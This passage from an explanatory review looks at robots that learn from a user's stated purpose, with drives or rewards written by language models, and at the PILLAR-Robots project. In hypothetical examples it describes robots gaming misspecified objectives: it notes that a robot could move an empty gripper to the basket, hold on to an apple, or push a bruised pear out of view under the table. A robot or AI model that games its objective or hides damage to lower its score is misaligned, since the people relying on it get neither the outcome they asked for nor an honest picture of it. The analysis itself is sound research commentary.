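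The size of the improvement is hard to judge. The paper plots the success rates without giving the numbers, and calls the improvement significant without reporting a statistical test. The error bars show one standard error, but with only three runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average if the results are roughly normally distributed.

LEXA's failure to pick up and place a cube also calls for caution, because it had done this with two blocks in its original tests. Those tests used a different arm and scene, and the training may have been longer. The new result shows that LEXA didn't learn the skill under these conditions, but not that it needs a purpose to learn it.

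### Separating the purpose from the other help

The robot with a purpose had three advantages over LEXA: it was told which cube mattered, it started near that cube, and it received points for approaching and lifting it. Only the first came from the user's sentence, and the other two were added by hand. The points for lifting are a form of reward shaping that would help a robot learn to grasp whichever cube it practised with.

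The most useful missing comparison is with a robot that has the same starting aid and rewards, but whose target cube changes at random between attempts. Over 300 attempts, for example, it would practise about 100 times with each cube, while the robot with a purpose would practise 300 times with the blue one. If the robot with a purpose still did better on blue goals, its focus would explain the advantage, but if both robots learned to place the blue cube equally well, the aids would explain their success.

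The experiment does include one fair comparison, between the robots with the blue and green purposes, which had the same aids. Each did better with its own cube, so the purpose directed what the robot learned. But this doesn't show that concentrating on one cube works better than giving the same help with all three.

The toy kitchens, where every system began near the same object, provide some evidence on the starting position. After 100 to 150 practice attempts per object, Mendonca and colleagues had the robot try to reproduce goal images, with ten trials for each.

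| System | Open the cabinet | Pick up the knife | Open the fridge | Open the top shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ALAN | 100% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Starting near an object was not enough for LEXA, so the rewards probably mattered in the cube experiment too. Training once without the reward for lifting and once without the reward for being near would show how much each reward contributed.

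The language model's contribution is also uncertain. Finding the blue cube in a list of five objects requires little more than matching a word. A request to learn about fruit would be a better test, because the model would have to decide whether a greengrocer's tomatoes count as fruit.

A related study makes it more plausible that focus itself helps. In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli and Santucci (2025) directed a robot's practice towards goals that resembled situations the user had rewarded before. Both in a grid world and on a real robot, the focused learner collected more of the rewards its user cared about than one without this bias. The benefit was greatest when there were many distracting goals, presumably because an unfocused learner then spreads its practice more thinly.

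### Asking a model what is interesting

A vision-language model can judge a whole scene instead of picking objects from a list. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, used this to guide a simulated arm at a desk with buttons, two blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. The arm first explored out of curiosity alone, using ensemble disagreement as LEXA does. GPT-4 then looked at pairs of images from this period and picked the more interesting one in each. A network learned a reward from these choices, and the arm explored again with

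r = α × interest + β × disagreement.

In the main version, α is 1 and β is 0 until the predicted interest reaches roughly the top quarter of its usual range. Then α drops to 0.1 and β rises to 1. The robot might therefore move to the drawer first, then try actions whose results it can't predict.

Over a million steps, this arm interacted with most of the objects more often than an arm that followed disagreement alone and mostly stretched itself out. There were again only three runs, but Sancaktar and colleagues also tested the parts of the reward separately. Without disagreement, the arm kept to the buttons, the drawer and one nearby block. The researchers also tried six pairs of fixed weights, and none did better than the switching rule. When the weight on interest was high, the arm again kept to a few objects. This is a reason to doubt the fixed, equal weights in the cube experiment, although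 keeping to a few objects matters less when only one cube is relevant.

In the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that holding an object, pushing one or opening the drawer was interesting, and that stretching the arm without touching anything was not, so they had described in words what they wanted the robot to practise. In another version, GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk from a single image, and the arm handled objects about as often. But the researchers had also selected the image pairs with a hand-written test of what is interesting.

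A model can also propose what to try next. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, Lee, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate new arrangements of objects and check whether they were feasible before an arm attempted them. In a simulation with five objects, a policy trained on the resulting data reached 58 per cent of its test goals, compared with 8 per cent using data from the better of two curiosity methods and 50 per cent using data collected by people. However, the system used ready-made programs for picking up and placing objects, so unlike the robot with the cubes, it didn't have to discover how to do this.

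### What gets lost between the sentence and the reward

Cartoni and colleagues saved the user from writing a reward for each object, but they still had to define what counts as manipulating one. They count being near the object and lifting it by 5 cm, whatever the user's sentence asks for. This suits cubes and pears, but a robot told to learn about drawers would get no reward for opening one, because opening a drawer doesn't lift it.

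The explorer receives only the list of relevant objects, so the verb in the user's sentence has no direct effect. If a user said "learn to keep away from blue objects", the language model might well list the blue cube as relevant, and the robot would then earn points for approaching and lifting it.

The purposes in the experiment contained no prohibitions, and the reward had no penalty for damage. A robot practising with the blue cube could sweep the red one off the table without losing any reward. Focus may protect objects unrelated to the purpose, because the robot has less reason to touch them, but it exposes relevant ones, such as the fruit in a greengrocer's shop, to more clumsy practice. If a pear slips from the gripper and lands in a way the ensemble can't yet predict, the robot could even receive slightly more reward for dropping it.

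## A spoken purpose turned into drives

The researchers who built the blue-cube robot fixed in advance the points it earned for approaching and lifting whatever its user asked for. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) had language models write new scores for each request. Their system talks with the user until she accepts its description of what she wants. It then divides the description into missions and writes a drive for each one that measures how urgent that mission is.

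### From a request to a drive

A user might say "Sort the cylinders on the table" and show the robot a picture of the result. Several models then share the work.

| Job | Model | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | OpenAI's Whisper | The request as text |
| Interpret the picture | OpenAI's GPT-4o | A description of the scene and a guess at what the user wants |
| Clarify the request | phi4:14b | A paragraph that the user accepts |
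| List the missions | A second copy of phi4:14b | End states, each with a weight |
| Write the drives | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | A line of Python code for each mission |

The prompt for the clarifying model describes the robot, its surroundings and everything its sensors can measure. This lets the model ask about details the robot will need, such as which basket each colour belongs in, or reply that the robot can't do the job. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues based the dialogue on the way people often check with each other by asking "Is this what you meant?", so it ends when the user says yes.

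The robot asks questions because its designers gave it an alignment need. Like the need for a charged battery, this need has a drive, which motivates the robot to seek clarification until it has a coherent description of the purpose. The paper gives no formula for this drive. In practice, the robot stops asking when the user accepts the description, even if the description is wrong.

Each mission consists of a label for an end state, such as "object_in_hand", and a weight for its priority. Its drive must be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission, and must rise smoothly as the robot gets further from fulfilling it. Unlike a sparse reward, a smooth drive gives the robot feedback on its progress.

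The drives go into e-MDB, a control program that the same research group at the Universidade da Coruña in Spain had developed for robots that keep learning. As Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots*, a goal in this program is a state that lowers a drive. The robot has to find such states and learn to reach them.

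In an invented example, the mission "cylinder in basket" has a weight of 0.7, and its drive is the cylinder's distance from the basket divided by 0.8 m. A cylinder 0.4 m away gives a drive of 0.5 and a weighted drive of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Both fall to zero when the cylinder reaches the basket.

If the language model mistakenly measures the gripper's distance to the basket instead of the cylinder's, the robot can bring the drive to zero by moving its empty gripper to the basket while the cylinder stays on the table. The objective is misspecified in the same way as the height score for the Lego brick. Watching a successful run might not reveal the mistake, because the two distances are practically the same while the gripper is carrying the cylinder.

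### The drives for two apples

One test purpose was to arrange apples by colour, with the red apple on the right of the table and the green one on the left. The models produced four missions from a carefully written description of this purpose. Here x and y are positions on the table.

| Mission | Weight | What the drive measures |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | The hand's distance from the red apple in x plus its distance in y, plus 1 if the gripper is empty |
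| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | How far the apple's x falls short of 0.5, or zero if it doesn't |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | The same sum for the green apple |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | How far the apple's x exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't |

Each drive makes sense by itself. A red apple at x = 0.3 gives a drive of 0.2 for the second mission, which falls to zero when the apple reaches the middle of the table. The weights increase because the model was prompted to give later steps higher weights.

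The drives could, however, reward the wrong behaviour when added together. Suppose the red apple lies at x = 0.8 and the green one at x = 0.2, both at the same y, and the robot has just let go of the green apple. Both apples are in the right place and the robot's hand is empty. The weighted drives add up to 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92. If the robot grasps the green apple again without moving it, the total falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A robot that minimised this total would keep holding the apple, much as the Lego arm held on to its brick. Whether the real robot would do so depends on how its control program combines the drives.

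The two "in hand" missions are steps in a plan, and a robot may not need a language model to supply them. Fallas Hernández and colleagues tested this on a simulated fruit-sorting task. The robot had to pick up a piece of fruit, weigh it and put it in the basket for accepted or rejected fruit. It chose among eight ready-made actions, such as grasping a fruit or passing it to the other hand.

The robot received a reward for the task only when it sorted a fruit correctly. It worked out the intermediate steps in two ways. Once it could reliably recognise the situations in which an action led to a goal, it made reaching those situations a new goal. It also looked for goals it had already learned that would bring about such a situation, and linked them to the new task.

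With both methods, the robot settled at about 5 actions per fruit, compared with 11 when it used only the first method and 4 when the researchers rewarded every helpful action. With only the first method, the robot got worse partway through because it stopped pursuing the goal of putting fruit on the scale once it had mastered it, although it still needed that skill for sorting. The links prevented this by keeping the earlier goal active while the robot was pursuing the sorting goal.

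This suggests that a single drive for the finished result can sometimes be enough, so a language model would have fewer formulas to get wrong. But the robot had first practiced with the fruit and the scale in separate phases, and its designers had written the eight actions.

### Understanding 45 vague requests

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the dialogue on three purposes: arranging the apples, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each purpose they wrote 15 vague requests that a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and chose three pictures of the intended result. The system processed the requests with and without a picture, and with and without a dialogue.

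They then compared each final description with one they had written themselves. A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score was the cosine similarity of the two embeddings a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, it is 4/5 = 0.8 for the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1).

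The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without a dialogue, a picture raised the score, and the difference was statistically significant for the apples and for sorting the cylinders. With a dialogue, scores were consistently high for all three purposes. A picture added little to them, but it shortened the average conversation from 4.5 rounds to 3. Some conversations without a picture took 11 rounds.

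These results are good evidence that asking questions helps, but weaker evidence that the system understood what a user meant, because texts with similar wording can have opposite meanings. Suppose a program represents each text only by how often each word occurs. "Put the pears in the crate" and "do not put the pears in the crate" would have a cosine similarity of 8/√80, or about 0.89. If "largest" and "smallest" were swapped in the stacking instructions, the new text would have a similarity of exactly 1 to the original, although the robot would build the stack upside down. The embedding model in the study is more sophisticated than a word count, but the experiments did not test whether it can detect negation or differences in word order.

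The reference descriptions also contain details that a vague request leaves out. In the sorting task, the red cylinder goes into the green basket and the blue one into the yellow basket. Without a picture, the system could learn this only from the person answering its questions. The paper doesn't identify that person. Someone who already knew the intended arrangement would find the questions easier to answer than a shopkeeper with only a rough idea of what she wants.

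Some of these details make the purpose specific to one table. The reference for the apples gives each apple an object number and requires the red one to end up at an x-position above 0.5. In the purpose framework, the robot should work out such details for itself, but here the dialogue fixes some of them in advance, so a different table might require a new conversation.

### When an accepted description is still unclear

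An expert then judged whether each set of missions would achieve the purpose with suitable weights, and whether each drive was correct. The carefully written descriptions led to valid missions for all three purposes. For the vague requests, a dialogue made valid missions much more common, so the researchers evaluated only the drives that followed a dialogue.

The drives for sorting cylinders were almost always valid, but those for stacking failed in 6 out of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute the stacking failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the dialogue. The dialogue was supposed to end only when the user was satisfied, so the user's approval did not guarantee that a description was clear, let alone correct. A user can easily approve a long paragraph without noticing that it puts two cylinders in the wrong order, especially after 11 rounds of questions.

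The researchers noticed that when a description was ambiguous, running the last two stages again often produced different drives, whereas a clear description produced essentially the same ones each time. The system could therefore generate the drives several times and return to the user if the results differed. This check would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as measuring the gripper's distance instead of the cylinder's.

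For the final test, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. The researchers did ten runs of 50 trials each. The robot consistently needed three or four steps, close to the minimum, and reached the goal faster than a robot that explored only for novelty. The researchers used both a simulator and a physical robot but don't report how many runs used each.

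A robot that has no information about the task is easy to beat. A comparison with drives written by an engineer would have shown how much the language models' mistakes reduced the robot's performance. Each step was presumably a whole action, as in the fruit-sorting experiment, since three or four steps would be too few if the robot had to learn every movement of its arm.

All these purposes describe results the robot should produce. None involves learning a class of skills for later or obeying a prohibition. Prohibitions are hard to express as a list of end states. Suppose GPT-4.1 wrote a drive for "no bruised pears" that counted the bruised pears in the camera's view. The drive would stay at zero until the first bruise, so it couldn't help the robot prevent that bruise. Since the pear can't heal, the robot could then lower the drive only by getting the pear out of view, perhaps by pushing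 it under the table.

### Why write the drives down?

A single network could take the spoken request and control the robot directly, as RT-2 does. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues object that such a network contains no explicit goals or motivations, so its behaviour would be hard to interpret, regulate or change. They also worry that it would bypass the process by which a robot discovers goals and builds skills through its own experience. SayCan can only choose from a fixed set of skills. In the system built by Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues, the language models contribute general knowledge about what people mean, and the robot still has to learn how to lower its drives.

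The argument about inspection is convincing for engineers. An engineer who reads the faulty basket drive can see that it measures the wrong distance and correct that one line, which isn't possible with the millions of weights in a network. But the system is meant for people who know nothing about missions or drives, and they approve only the paragraph. The apple drives show that reading may not be enough either, since each formula looks reasonable and the problem appears only in their sum. Testing the drives in training, as Eureka did with its rewards, would require a separate measure of success.

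### What PILLAR-Robots has shown

The work on drives was part of PILLAR-Robots, a four-year EU project that also funded the blue-cube experiments in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The project was due to end in September 2026. It involved six organisations in Spain, France, Italy and Greece and received close to 4 million euros from the EU.

In November 2026, the coordinating university announced that the partners had implemented and validated e-MDB through demonstrators in three fields (Universidade da Coruña, *O CITIC da UDC impulsa unha nova xeración de robots*, 2026).

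| Field | What the partners built |
|---|---|
| Farming and food | Robots that handle, select and sort fruit and vegetables by features such as size and shape |
| Education and entertainment | A setting for learning to program with a small robot called Robobo, and a museum guide based on the TIAGo robot |
| Industry | Algorithms that improve a robot's grasp, and a robot that assists workers |

The announcement gives no success rates, numbers of trials or comparisons with other methods, so it shows that the machines exist but not how well they work or how much their purposes contribute. CORDIS's *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots* lists a report on performance indicators for picking, sorting and packing produce among the project's documents. Results on those indicators would be much more useful to a greengrocer than the word "validated".

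Retail is the least clear case. The project planned demonstrations in industrial or retail settings. CITIC's *Richard Duro calls for more autonomous, safe and explainable robotics* (2026) reports that Duro, the project's coordinator, presented progress in retail in March, but the November announcement describes industrial work and doesn't mention a shop.

Official reports also mix achievements with plans. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, tests in real settings had started by March 2025. The same page lists a ready-to-use product and business agreements with ten partners under "results", and savings or productivity gains of 20 per cent under long-term impacts. These look like targets, since the page gives no measurements for them and says elsewhere that the project "will" build its demonstrators.

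*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the project, argues that nobody can align a robot fully with human values, because people disagree about which values to include and who may choose them, the values change over time, and no description covers every exception. The paper therefore asks when the remaining risk of mistakes is acceptable. The risk must be limited, there must be a public justification for imposing it on the people it affects, and the judgement that it is acceptable must be open to revision.

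Van Lier and colleagues would tolerate fairly frequent failures if the damage is contained and easy to repair, but they would not accept a catastrophic or irreversible harm just because it is unlikely. By this standard, failing to stack cylinders in 6 cases out of 15 might be acceptable on a laboratory table, but the same failure rate would not be acceptable for a rule about keeping away from people.

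One proposal is to introduce robots in four stages. Developers first test what the robot can do and make sure its appearance doesn't suggest abilities it lacks. Experts then decide which settings suit it. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital tries it out gradually, with several people overseeing it, and works out which learned behaviours are acceptable to everyone affected. In the last stage, the robot moves into private homes, where these behaviours form an "authorized envelope" that limits what it may learn.

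The proposal suggests a sensible place to make the first mistakes, but nobody has tested it, and it doesn't explain how to keep a learning robot inside the envelope. A program that compared each new drive with a list of permitted ones would allow "pears in crate", but the robot could still hit a customer while carrying the pears.
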